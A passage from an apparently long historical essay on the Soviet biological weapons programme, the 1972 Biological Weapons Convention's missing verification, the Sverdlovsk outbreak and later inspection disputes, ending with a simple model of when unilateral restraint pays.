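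Leitenberg had argued more strongly the other way in his 2012 book with Zilinskas. Warrick (2012), in the *Washington Post*, quotes them as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. Warrick reports that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

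The two statements are compatible. A government might decide to break a treaty for its own reasons, then copy what it thinks its rival is making. The earlier part of the operation, which misled Moscow about which microbes the Americans had chosen, could have influenced Soviet choices even if nobody had sent a false report after 1969. If so, the FBI and the Army did not cause the Soviet violation, but they may have made part of it larger, which is still serious.

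### Other reasons for the expansion

Ovchinnikov had a strong motive that did not depend on Nixon. From the 1930s until 1964 Soviet leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state had banned it from biology. By 1970 Soviet biologists were far behind the West. Ovchinnikov, then 36 and already a full member of the Academy of Sciences, became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo and also advised the commission that ran the arms industry.

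According to Pasechnik, whom Zilinskas cites, Ovchinnikov modelled his memorandum on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov asked for a long commitment and large sums of state money. Former weapons scientists say he claimed that the Central Committee would ignore an offer of ten drugs but fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas isn't sure he said it. Several of these scientists also thought that he had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted the programme for the influence and funding it would bring him.

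The CISSM lecture names Aleksandr Baev as one of three other scientists who joined Ovchinnikov in the 1971 appeal. Baev later recalled in his autobiography that he was first alerted to the new genetics by a paper in *Nature* on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes, together with news that Congress was giving American geneticists ten million dollars. The paper appeared on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement. Baev's account suggests that he was following American genetics that winter rather than Nixon's decision on biological weapons.

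A scientist's ambition does not explain why generals agreed to fund biological weapons. The main advocate among them was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and believed that these weapons would dominate future wars. By the late 1960s, colleagues in the Defence Ministry were complaining that his programme was not solving any problems and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened these critics, since the Americans had also concluded that biological weapons had little military use.

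Disbelief could most plausibly have mattered by weakening the case of the Soviet officers who wanted to close the programme. A believable renunciation would have helped them, so Smirnov needed an answer to it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to companies and universities. Evidence for this story was easy to find. Before 1969 the US Army had placed 288 contracts for its programme with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms. In November 1970 an American military journal led with an article about weapons that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. In Moscow, such an article in an official journal almost always meant that the authorities approved of the idea.

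No available document shows Smirnov making this argument, and Zilinskas offers it as a reconstruction. It explains why a general might have found it useful to say he disbelieved the renunciation, even if he was unsure. If the FBI's false reports reached Smirnov's opponents, they would have made the opponents' position harder to defend.

The General Staff also thought in the early 1970s that the wider military balance heavily favoured the United States, which had better missiles, better control of its nuclear forces and more warheads that could strike separate targets. The Soviet Union expected to be in worse condition than its enemy after a full nuclear war. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that contagious diseases might have been meant to kill American survivors and slow the country's recovery. But the scientists lacked the clearance to know the war plans, and the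 weapons the Soviet Union built do not suit this purpose well. Leitenberg testified that its spray tanks and bomblets could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

Soviet biological weapons could reach China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and in April 1970 two Soviet officials told Americans that Moscow would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner, later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the weapons scientists whom Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the target, because it could put so many soldiers along a border of 4,300 kilometres. If they were right, it hardly mattered whether the Americans had stopped their own programme. But a disease released in China might have spread into neighbouring countries, and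 Soviet nuclear weapons were already vastly superior to China's, so a planner would have needed a special reason to choose biological weapons.

The chance of a one-sided advantage is the explanation that most clearly requires the leaders to have believed Nixon. Zilinskas describes the appeal of weapons that no adversary knew about and so could not defend against. Secrecy served this purpose, although it meant that the weapons could not deter anyone. But a government that had signed a treaty and did not want to be caught would also have kept the weapons secret, so the secrecy does not show which motive the leaders had.

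Brezhnev may also have had political reasons. He was improving relations with the United States despite some opposition at home, and a large secret weapons programme would have reassured his critics. Zilinskas quotes him as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as their military programmes continued. But he left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry, and Danilevich remembered him trembling during exercises when he had to decide about nuclear weapons. He may have approved the biological programme without thinking much about what the Americans were doing.

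Soviet leaders also had an old habit of matching American weapons. In the secret decree of August 1967 that Garthoff tried to obtain, they reviewed the evidence of an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding preparations. They were right about the American programme at that time. Four years later, officials used to this reasoning could have kept applying it without concluding that Nixon had lied.

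These motives make it likely that the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme even without the FBI's operation. Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon an important factor but does not list it separately among his six reasons for the decision. It appears there only in the claim by Soviet scientists that the country had to answer similar American work. Disbelief probably made the decision easier to defend inside the government. It is harder to tell whether Smirnov's critics would have won if Soviet generals had fully believed the renunciation. The critics might have, since by Domaradskij's account they had already come close.

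### The papers that would settle it

The party papers already open to historians, including those Hoffman disclosed, date from the last years of the Cold War, so they cannot be used to answer these questions. The most useful Soviet papers would be Ovchinnikov's memorandum, the 1971 edict, the Central Committee's decision number 444-138 of 25 June 1973, and officials' notes and drafts for each. They would show whether anyone cited a hidden American programme as a reason for the expansion.

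Even then, a historian would have to read them with suspicion, because an official who wanted money might have cited an American programme he did not believe in, just as Defence Minister Yazov kept to the cover story in a secret memorandum of 1990. Papers not written to persuade anyone would be better evidence. The GRU must have graded the reliability of its agents, and its assessments from 1970 and 1971 would show whether it trusted the reports of a continuing American programme and who received them. If the GRU privately judged that the Americans had stopped, but the General Staff told the Politburo that they had not, that would support Zilinskas's view that the heads of the intelligence services knew the truth, and count against Alibek's broader claim about the most senior officials. Minutes of the discussions before the Soviet Union signed the Convention would help test Shevchenko's account.

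Russia is unlikely to release any of this soon, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Russia has made it a crime to divulge information about the old weapons programme. The American records may be easier to obtain. They include the CIA study that followed Pasechnik's defection and the FBI and Army files on the deception. Those files should show what the operators told Moscow after November 1969, through whom, and whether they ever sent a correction.

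## Could either side have checked the other?

In the 1970s each government had to judge the other without seeing its secret papers, and the treaty they signed in 1972 gave neither a right to enter the other's laboratories. American officials wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was cheating, and most also wanted Soviet leaders to accept that the United States was not. Proving restraint is harder than exposing cheating, because a government has to satisfy its rival about every building it owns, while a single defector or incriminating building can expose a cheat.

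### Why the treaty has no inspections

Britain developed the idea of a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1967 and 1968. In *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, Zanders (2018) traces the negotiations through British and United Nations records. He reports that British officials thought strict verification impossible, and that several senior officials had serious misgivings about going ahead without it. He suggests that Soviet opposition to intrusive inspection helped persuade Britain to leave chemical weapons out of the treaty, because banning them would have required such inspection.

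In 1968 the American government warned London that it would feel obliged to attack any treaty without verification, and the British put forward a discussion paper instead of a draft. By November 1969 Nixon was supporting a British draft that had no inspections. His renunciation probably explains much of the change, since a government that has already decided to give up a weapon has less reason to insist on inspections than one that means to keep it until it can check on its rival. By 1971, Zanders writes, Western governments were refusing to consider verification for biological weapons because they believed that a ban was largely unverifiable. Soviet refusal therefore only partly explains the lack of inspections.

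British ministers gave their reasons in Parliament. Fred Mulley, who had presented the draft in Geneva, said in July 1969 that no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons illicitly, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of debates. George Thomson, a Foreign Office minister, said that many states would find the necessary inspections too intrusive to accept, and that even these could not rule out secret production (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*). The ministers were right that no guarantee was possible, but they set too high a standard. As Meselson argues, inspections that don't find everything can still deter a cheat who fears they might find something.

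Other arms treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal introduction written for the United Nations, that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the American and Soviet missile agreements relied on satellites and radar. The Soviet Union could therefore keep foreigners out and still let the Americans count its missile silos. But no satellite could show which microbe a factory was growing, so checking compliance with the biological treaty depended much more on access to the sites.

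### The text of the British draft

Historians disagree about whether Britain ever proposed inspections. Leitenberg told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification from the British draft, while Tucker and Mahan write that the draft never included it. The British draft of 10 July 1969, which Zanders quotes, mostly supports Tucker and Mahan, since it provided for no routine inspections. Under Article III, a government that believed an enemy had used germs against it could complain to the United Nations Secretary-General, who was to investigate without delay. A government that suspected another of secretly making the weapons had to complain to the Security Council and ask for an investigation.

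Leitenberg is right, though, that the negotiators removed something. In November 1971 Joseph Godber, another Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the British draft differed from the final one mainly in containing an express ban on use and a complaints procedure involving the Secretary-General (Hansard (1971)). The Secretary-General's investigators would have worked on site in the victim's country. Mulley had explained that this investigation could be automatic because the complaining government would let the investigators in. The deleted procedure would therefore have allowed the investigation of an attack but not the inspection of factories.

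This procedure would not have exposed Biopreparat, since no government could complain about an attack that had not happened. A complaint about a secret factory would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zanders thinks the British wanted to prevent vetoes with a resolution in which the Council would promise in advance to consider complaints urgently. Even under that resolution, the Secretary-General could investigate a suspected factory only if the Council asked him to.

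The Soviet Union and its allies put forward their own draft on 30 March 1971. The *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) banned possession but did not separately ban use. Parties would consult one another about problems. A party that found another in breach could take "all possible evidence" to the Security Council, and every party promised to cooperate with any Council investigation.

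Several governments saw the weakness of this plan at once. Nigeria's delegate warned that a permanent member might use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Dutch proposed that experts establish the facts before the Council made any political judgement, and Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden also wanted to separate the two stages. Lord Lothian, for Britain, argued that a quick and automatic investigation of any attack would deter secret production too, because a state could not hope to use its weapons undetected. He also said that he would not make the Secretary-General's role an issue of principle. His argument about deterrence assumed that a government makes such weapons because it plans to use them. Leitenberg infers from the limited range of the Soviet weapons that Europe and China would have been the targets, but he leaves open what the leaders meant to do with them.

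On 5 August 1971 the American and Soviet delegations introduced identical drafts based on the Soviet text. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme at almost exactly the same time.

The complaint procedure, now Article VI, has stayed much as the Soviet delegation drafted it. A government asking for an investigation must supply evidence that it may be unable to get without one. Even a government with good evidence against the Soviet Union would have faced a Soviet veto.

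### Sverdlovsk

In both 1969 and 1971, the American government considered its intelligence on Soviet biological weapons poor, and the treaty did nothing to improve it. Western governments did not learn Biopreparat's purpose until one of its directors told them, about fifteen years after it was founded.

Before that, their best clue was the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people in April and May 1979. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible, since anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock and people do catch it from infected animals. Soviet doctors later presented a detailed version in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths.

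American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory and that the victims had inhaled them. Their information came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. Meselson reviewed it for the government and doubted the sources' truthfulness and medical knowledge, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told officials he had noticed nothing extraordinary, which made Meselson more sceptical. The agencies were right, though Meselson's caution was reasonable given the weak evidence.

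Meselson later led the study that settled the question. He took American and Russian researchers to the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet collapse. They could not inspect the military base, so they reconstructed the outbreak from evidence about its victims. Local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed survivors and bereaved families. The Meselson Archive includes material from one of these interviews, held through an interpreter in 1992. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and worked out where most of the patients had lived and spent their days in early April 1979.

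*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Some who lived in other districts had attended army reserve classes inside the zone that week. Livestock had died of anthrax along the same line in villages farther south, up to about 50 kilometres away. The researchers found from weather records that this line ran parallel to the northerly wind of 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. They concluded that a cloud of anthrax had escaped from the laboratory that day.

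The map is convincing because bad meat would not have made people ill in a straight line downwind of an army base. The same cloud also killed livestock, so Soviet officials could point to real anthrax in local animals, which helps to explain how the cover story lasted.

In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the study "definitive proof", and he was right about the source of the anthrax. But the map could not show why the army had been growing it, because the treaty allows military scientists to handle anthrax to test vaccines. The study also could not have been done while the Soviet government controlled access to the victims' families. In 1979 the United States had evidence of an accident at a military laboratory, but not enough to prove to a doubtful government that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. The United States never took the case to the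 Security Council.

### Pasechnik, Yeltsin and the visits

Vladimir Pasechnik contacted British diplomats on a business trip to France in October 1989. He had directed an institute and could describe the purpose of its work, which no satellite photograph or map of victims could have shown. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials knew he was revealing details and decided to keep concealing the programme.

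The American and British governments protested privately in 1990 and did not use the treaty's complaint procedure. They had good reasons, since they wanted to protect Gorbachev and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. But the treaty's other parties had also given up biological weapons on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same, and the two governments were now keeping from them the best evidence that it had not.

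Private pressure got Western experts into some of the buildings. In January 1991 an American and British team visited the four main Biopreparat institutes. At Obolensk the lights in a test chamber did not work, and when a British visitor switched on his torch, a Soviet official tried to take it from him. At Vector a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, which the institute was not supposed to have, and his superiors quickly denied it. None of this would have proved much to someone who knew nothing about the institutes, but the evasions gave visitors who had heard Pasechnik's account good evidence that he was telling the truth.

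Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin promised to close it and dismiss the officers who had run it, but left them in their posts. New defectors came forward, and that September the United States and Britain said the work was continuing. The three governments then signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow, and Russia committed to opening the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

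The visits that followed were to civilian sites. Western teams saw former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to the United States and Britain in return. The three governments never agreed on how to visit the military sites. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says made the talks fail between 1993 and 1996. He adds that Yeltsin had lost interest long before then, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

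The American and European aid programmes that opened the Biopreparat and agriculture institutes worked better, because those institutes needed the money. But Russia had let visitors in where it had least to lose, and the army's laboratories, the main reason for the Trilateral Statement, stayed closed.

### Whether inspectors can recognise a weapons laboratory

In 1991 the parties to the Convention asked a group of government experts to identify possible ways to verify compliance, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol. Their mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2024) quote, called for measures that were "reliable" but also "as non-intrusive as possible". These aims conflict at a dual-use laboratory, because inspectors trying to judge its purpose would want to read its records, take samples and talk to junior staff in private, and companies would object to much of this.

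Under the draft protocol of 2001, governments would declare certain laboratories and plants, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and parties could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation. The chairman had already weakened the text to meet American objections, and many of America's allies regarded it as the least they could accept.

Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. He said the traditional approach to verification, which had worked well for many other types of weapons, was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". He thought the protocol would not help detect cheating or do much to deter it, but would put commercial secrets and American defensive research at risk. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that few governments had expected him to reject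 the whole form of the negotiations as well as the draft.

How strong Mahley's objection is depends partly on the size of the programme that inspectors are looking for, as some invented figures show. Suppose a country has 500 biological laboratories and plants, 45 of which secretly work on weapons, roughly the number in the Soviet programme. Inspectors visit five sites a year at random, and the cover story survives nine out of ten visits to a guilty site. Each visit then has a chance of 0.09 × 0.1, or 0.9 per cent, of exposing the programme. Over 18 years there would be 90 visits, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

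1 − 0.991⁹⁰ = 56 per cent

If only three sites were secretly working on weapons, the same inspectors would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. Even poor inspections could therefore have been a serious risk to the Soviet programme, while a country with a small programme could probably have ignored them. These figures overstate the inspectors' chances, since they assume that a government would let them choose any site, including military ones, which Russia refused to do after 1992.

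Inspections also burden honest countries. In the example, most visits would be to innocent sites. An inspector who was easily alarmed would accuse vaccine makers, while one who was slow to suspect anything would miss the weapons plants. A defector's tip, satellite photographs or an unexplained outbreak would help inspectors decide where to look, so inspections would probably be more useful for checking specific suspicions than for searching at random.

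The Bush administration agreed with part of this argument. At the treaty's review conference in late 2001, it proposed that the Secretary-General send teams to investigate suspicious outbreaks or alleged attacks. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, notes that the government under investigation would have kept control of the area, and that laboratories and factories were excluded. Under this proposal, a team might have reached Sverdlovsk in 1979, though Soviet officials would have decided what it saw, and it could not have asked to visit Biopreparat's institutes. The European Union wanted investigations to cover suspicious facilities as well. Iran wanted a binding treaty to deal with all alleged breaches.

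Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate in exchange for annual meetings. The president of the conference adjourned it for eleven months. Rissanen argues that by complaining so much about cheating, American officials unintentionally made the case for verification, since a proper investigation could replace loose accusations with evidence. An investigation can do that only if the investigators can reach the evidence, and neither the American proposal nor the weakened protocol guaranteed that access.

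### Proving one's own restraint

After 1969 the United States had the opposite task of showing that a programme had ended. The Trilateral visits to American sites could not show this any better than the earlier tours of Fort Detrick. In 1994 a Russian team inspected the old wartime weapons factory in Indiana, where the drug company Pfizer had since made antibiotics. The fermentation hall was empty, but that could not prove that no other plant had taken over the work. If Pfizer had been using the hall, its tanks would have looked suspicious.

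Since 1986 the parties have tried to reduce this difficulty by exchanging information every year. Tuzmukhamedov explains that they report on their laboratories, vaccine plants and defensive research, and on any past weapons programmes. The commitment is political, so a state that sends nothing breaks no law. UNIDIR (1991), a June newsletter article from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discussed openness as a way to build confidence and deter cheating. Openness helps an honest government most when it is routine, because a laboratory where foreign scientists regularly work is harder to misuse than one opened to visitors for an afternoon.

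The American government did not always take this opportunity, according to diplomats whom Rissanen cites. They said its annual declarations omitted the secret defensive projects that journalists revealed in September 2001. She could not check this, because the declarations were confidential. If the diplomats were right, the omission was a mistake even if every project was legal. A foreign government that found out about the undeclared work would have had reason to distrust the rest of the declaration, including the parts that were complete.

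Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has claimed that American-funded laboratories there were part of a military biological programme. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories worked on public health and disease surveillance. The money came from the American programme set up to secure former Soviet weapons sites. Aid from that programme had earlier reassured Washington about Russian institutes, but Moscow now used it as evidence against the United States.

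Russia called a consultative meeting of the treaty's parties in September 2022, which ended without agreement. Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The United Nations' disarmament office said that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had no mandate or capacity to investigate.

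Russia had presented little evidence, and few governments believed it. The accusation appears to have been false, and if so, an impartial investigation would have been the best way for the accused governments to show it. The treaty had no inspectorate to carry one out. The proposal failed for lack of support, but the three Western votes would have vetoed it anyway, and Russia could cite them as a sign that the West had something to hide. A procedure that a guilty government can block therefore also does little to help an innocent one clear its name.

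### The dispute since 2022

The parties set up a working group on verification and other subjects in December 2022. It had reached no agreement by the end of 2024 and continued to meet in 2025. One of the more ambitious proposals came from Kazakhstan (2024), home to the former weapons factory at Stepnogorsk. It suggested an international agency to carry out verification, manage the annual exchange of information and, if a member asked, help the Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The agency would have to work without hampering its members' economic or technological development. The negotiators of the 1990s had struggled with a similar condition, and the working group would still have to decide how much access an inspector could demand from a drug company.

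American accusations against Russia have become more definite. In 2014, according to Leitenberg, the United States was still questioning in its annual reports whether Russia was complying with the treaty. In its April 2025 report, the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. Russia denies this. The public version omits the intelligence behind the assessment, so other governments have to decide whether to trust American analysts. Many will remember that those analysts were right about Sverdlovsk but wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme.

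In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the Convention and said the United States would lead the effort. He gave no details of how it would work. Such a system could plausibly compare scientific papers, equipment purchases, satellite images and disease reports more quickly than human analysts. It might detect that a supposed vaccine institute publishes very little, or that a cluster of illness follows the wind direction. It would help most in choosing where to send inspectors.

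It would help much less with closed military laboratories, which publish little and do not release their records. A government hiding a programme would also have good reason to supply false data, as Soviet officials did with their figures for tainted meat. If Americans had built and trained the system, the Russian government would be unlikely to accept its finding that American laboratories had shown restraint. Russian officials would want to examine the software and the data, and would still have to ask whether the United States had declared every laboratory.

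## Was restraint worth it when the rival cheated?

The United States kept its promise, apart from the CIA's small stockpile, while the Soviet Union broke the same promise for about twenty years. Whether restraint was still worth it depends on how much harm the Soviet weapons could have done to Americans, and on whether American biological weapons would have reduced that harm.

### What the Soviet weapons could reach

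Leitenberg told Congress that Soviet bombers could not have carried their spray tanks and bomblets to the continental United States, apart from Alaska. In his CISSM lecture, he added that the spraying force had only about twenty Ilyushin-28s, a 1940s design, and that the army apparently had no biological munition for the battlefield.

Alibek's account, in his memoir with Handelman, is far more alarming. Besides the 1988 plan to arm SS-18 missiles with germs, he claims that by the 1970s Soviet engineers had adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles to carry them. He says New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up as targets in later meetings.

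Leitenberg rejects both claims. He accepts only one relevant missile test, which took place at Sary Shagan between 1974 and 1979 and used an older missile, the SS-11. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, he and Zilinskas wrote of the SS-18 system that "none was ever tested, and obviously none could ever have been employed".

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Both describe Soviet engineers working on missiles in the 1970s, and the meeting Alibek describes was about a plan rather than a missile on alert. Leitenberg was more cautious before Congress, saying only that there was no evidence of such a warhead. That is the safer conclusion while the army's archives remain closed.

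The dispute matters less to the United States than it first appears. Alibek himself said an SS-18 could carry ten 500-kiloton nuclear warheads, so the missile could already destroy New York. Loading one with anthrax would have left one fewer to carry nuclear warheads. Germs might have killed people who survived a nuclear attack, but a threat of retaliation that deterred a nuclear attack would presumably have deterred a biological one too.

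In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, a 2025 study of why states adopt these weapons, Cross and Carus think they are more likely to be used in covert attacks, including attacks on an enemy's economy, than in open warfare. Soviet agents could in principle have spread disease on American farms without a missile, and an American stock of anthrax would not have protected against that.

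### Europe, China and the nuclear deterrent

Europeans and Chinese were the most exposed. Leitenberg lists NATO's forces and bases in Europe among the likely targets, and many of those soldiers were American. According to the CISSM lecture, one aircraft could contaminate at least 1,000 square kilometres, so even twenty old bombers could have done terrible harm in a country as crowded as West Germany. So the Soviet violation did endanger Americans and their allies.

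Biological weapons would have done little to protect Americans. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Meselson said in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that he had no word strong enough for the retaliation any country known to have launched one would face. If the origin of an outbreak was disputed, having biological weapons would not have made it easier for a president to retaliate, because he would still have needed to know whom to attack. They would have helped only if he was sure who was responsible, thought a nuclear reply excessive, and could wait days for the enemy to fall ill. Cross and Carus point out that Britain and France also gave up their biological programmes and relied on nuclear weapons.

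Vaccines, masks and detectors would have been more useful, and the United States continued to work on defence, but it didn't know what to prepare for. Cross and Carus report that a former director of the National Intelligence Council, a senior body of American intelligence analysts, called the failure to assess the Soviet programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Knowledge of the programme is still incomplete. Restricted Data's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a blog post about Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, notes that they could identify only eleven of the twelve agents the Soviet Union had ready to produce. Stopping had a real disadvantage, because American weapons designers might have guessed better what their Soviet counterparts were doing if they had still been developing biological weapons themselves.

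The danger was also growing. The Soviet stockpile held only older agents, but according to the CISSM lecture, scientists had tested newer ones and had them ready by 1990. The Soviet Union collapsed the following year, so the United States was partly lucky that the cheating did it so little harm.

### Money, the treaty and the norm

The United States saved a modest amount of money. Laird's 1970 plan cut biological research by about $10 million a year, or some $200 million over two decades at the prices of the time. The Army also stopped buying biological weapons. But Meselson told PBS that the whole effort, though it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, was very small compared with what nuclear weapons required.

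The treaty was worth more. Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the renunciation with the treaty's rapid negotiation. The Soviet government broke the treaty from the start, but because it had signed, the American and British ambassadors could accuse it in 1990 of breaking a promise rather than merely complain about its weapons. Meselson argued that they could hardly have done so if the United States had still been making the same weapons. Western pressure helped bring about the visits of 1991 and Yeltsin's admission in 1992, though the Soviet collapse probably did more.

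The norm against these weapons is harder to value, because people disagree about how much it affects what governments do. Tucker thinks an old revulsion against poison and disease has played a key part in governments' reluctance to use biological weapons. Cross and Carus think governments have mostly left the weapons alone because the weapons are not very useful. They argue that states will readily sign away a weapon they don't want, especially if doing so earns them diplomatic credit. They also note that the number of programmes has not risen even though the norm has been increasingly challenged.

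The weapons' usefulness is hard to separate from the norm against them, though. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that biological weapons could be effective at causing mass casualties and still have little utility for a state that would risk drastic international action merely by admitting to them. Cross and Carus similarly argue that the weapons cannot deter anyone, because a government would have to announce that it had them, which is hardly possible when nearly every state has joined the ban. If so, the ban is part of the reason the weapons are useless, and the treaty deserves more credit than Cross and Carus give it.

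### Whether fewer states sought the weapon

Supporters of the renunciation claim that its largest benefit was to discourage other countries from developing biological weapons. Before Nixon took office, Meselson was already arguing that American policy could only stimulate others to arm, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966). He later told PBS that he believed many countries would have had "vigorous programs" if the United States had not stopped. The historian Ed Regis had called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Reviewing Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker called this excessively harsh, because he thought many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept them.

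The number of programmes does not obviously support Meselson and Tucker. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since 1900. Seven had them between the world wars, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after Nixon's announcement and after the Convention took effect. The number has since fallen, and in April 2025 the State Department said that only Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. But Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime, which had little to do with the American example.

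That explanation does not fit Iraq well, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. His programme ended because he lost the 1991 war and had to admit United Nations inspectors. Iraq is also a difficult case for Meselson, because it was the sort of state he had worried about, with large ambitions and no nuclear weapons, and the American renunciation did not stop it from building a production plant at Al Hakam. Tucker writes that American veterans of the war described the threat of an Iraqi germ attack as one of the most stressful parts of the experience. The plant that Russia and Iraq negotiated over in 1994 and 1995, while the inspectors were still working in Iraq, was meant to replace Al Hakam.

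Iraq sought biological weapons despite the American example, but we can't judge from one case how often that example dissuaded other states. The Americans could also press for Iraq's disarmament without having to defend a biological arsenal of their own, as Meselson had hoped.

Cross and Carus raise a more general problem for his argument about cost. If cheap biological weapons tempt states that cannot afford nuclear ones, many poor states should have built them. But research on the spread of both kinds of weapon does not support the idea that states use biological weapons as a stopgap until they have nuclear ones. Cross and Carus also find little evidence that states start programmes to match a rival. They note that years of Russian disinformation about secret American weapons work have not led any other country to arm.

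Yet they also write that fear of an enemy's weapons did motivate some states, especially before the Convention, citing the Allied programmes of the Second World War. Even there, they think American officials used poor intelligence about Germany to justify what they already wanted to do. The Soviet decree of 1967, which called for preparations to match the American ones, fits the same pattern. If the United States had kept its programme through the 1970s, other governments would have had a real programme to fear, or at least to cite as justification for their own.

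Their evidence about how programmes begin suggests that the renunciation may also have made it harder for scientists to persuade governments to start one. In several countries an influential scientist argued for the programme, often with only a vague idea of what the army would do with the weapons. Ovchinnikov's campaign in Moscow was similar. Such a scientist would have had a stronger case if the United States was still paying for the same research. After 1969 his opponents could point out that the Americans had reviewed the whole subject and given it up. This probably discouraged a few governments, but nobody can say which ones. When Statecraft asked Meselson whether more states would have the weapons if the Convention did not exist, he called it a very difficult question.

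### When restraint pays

A simple formula shows how much of this the United States needed to know before it decided. Let C be what a state saves by giving up a weapon, including money and any danger it avoids, such as the spread of the weapon to other states. Let a be what the weapon is worth to the state if its rival has one, and b what it is worth if the rival does not. Let p be the chance that the rival cheats. Restraint pays when:

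C > pa + (1 − p)b

The right-hand side is the average value of the weapon, weighted by how likely the rival is to cheat.

Suppose that C = 3, a = 1 and b = 0.5. These numbers, like the others below, are invented. The weapon is worth 0.5 if the rival is certain to be honest and 1 if the rival is certain to cheat, so its value is always well below 3. Restraint is therefore the better choice at every p, and the state can decide without knowing what its rival is doing, though it would still want to know in order to plan its defences.

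Now suppose that C = 6, a = 10 and b = 4. The average value of the weapon is 4 + 6p. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival cheats, the weapon is worth 5.2 and the state should give it up. If the chance is 50 per cent, the weapon is worth 7 and the state should keep it. The state should give up the weapon only when p is below one third. It saves twice as much by doing so as the state in the first example, but its decision depends on how likely its rival is to cheat, which it may have no way to check.

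Nixon's government treated biological weapons like the weapon in the first example, and chemical weapons like the one in the second. When Wheeler argued for keeping biological weapons, he was in effect arguing that a was larger than his colleagues thought. Historians have since found evidence in the Soviet programme that p was close to 1, but much less evidence that a was large for a country with nuclear weapons.

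In both examples the weapon is worth more when the rival has it too, but a weapon that works best against an unprepared enemy is worth more when the rival lacks it. If C = 3, a = 2 and b = 5, the average value is 5 − 3p, and restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is cheating is above two thirds. A state in this position would be more tempted to build the weapon if it thought its rival was honest. If Soviet leaders wanted a monopoly, they were in this position, and better proof of American sincerity would only have encouraged them.

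### If the American programme had continued

In the formula, the chance that the rival cheats does not depend on what the state decides. If keeping the American programme would have restrained the Soviet one, that would be a reason to keep it, and Regis's complaint would be much stronger.

The American programme did not prevent a Soviet one, since the two ran side by side until 1969. A critic could fairly reply that the Soviet programme was stagnant in the late 1960s, when the American one was at its height, and grew only after the Americans ended theirs. Moscow may have seen an opportunity, but Soviet scientists were seeking money for the new genetics in those years, which could also explain the growth.

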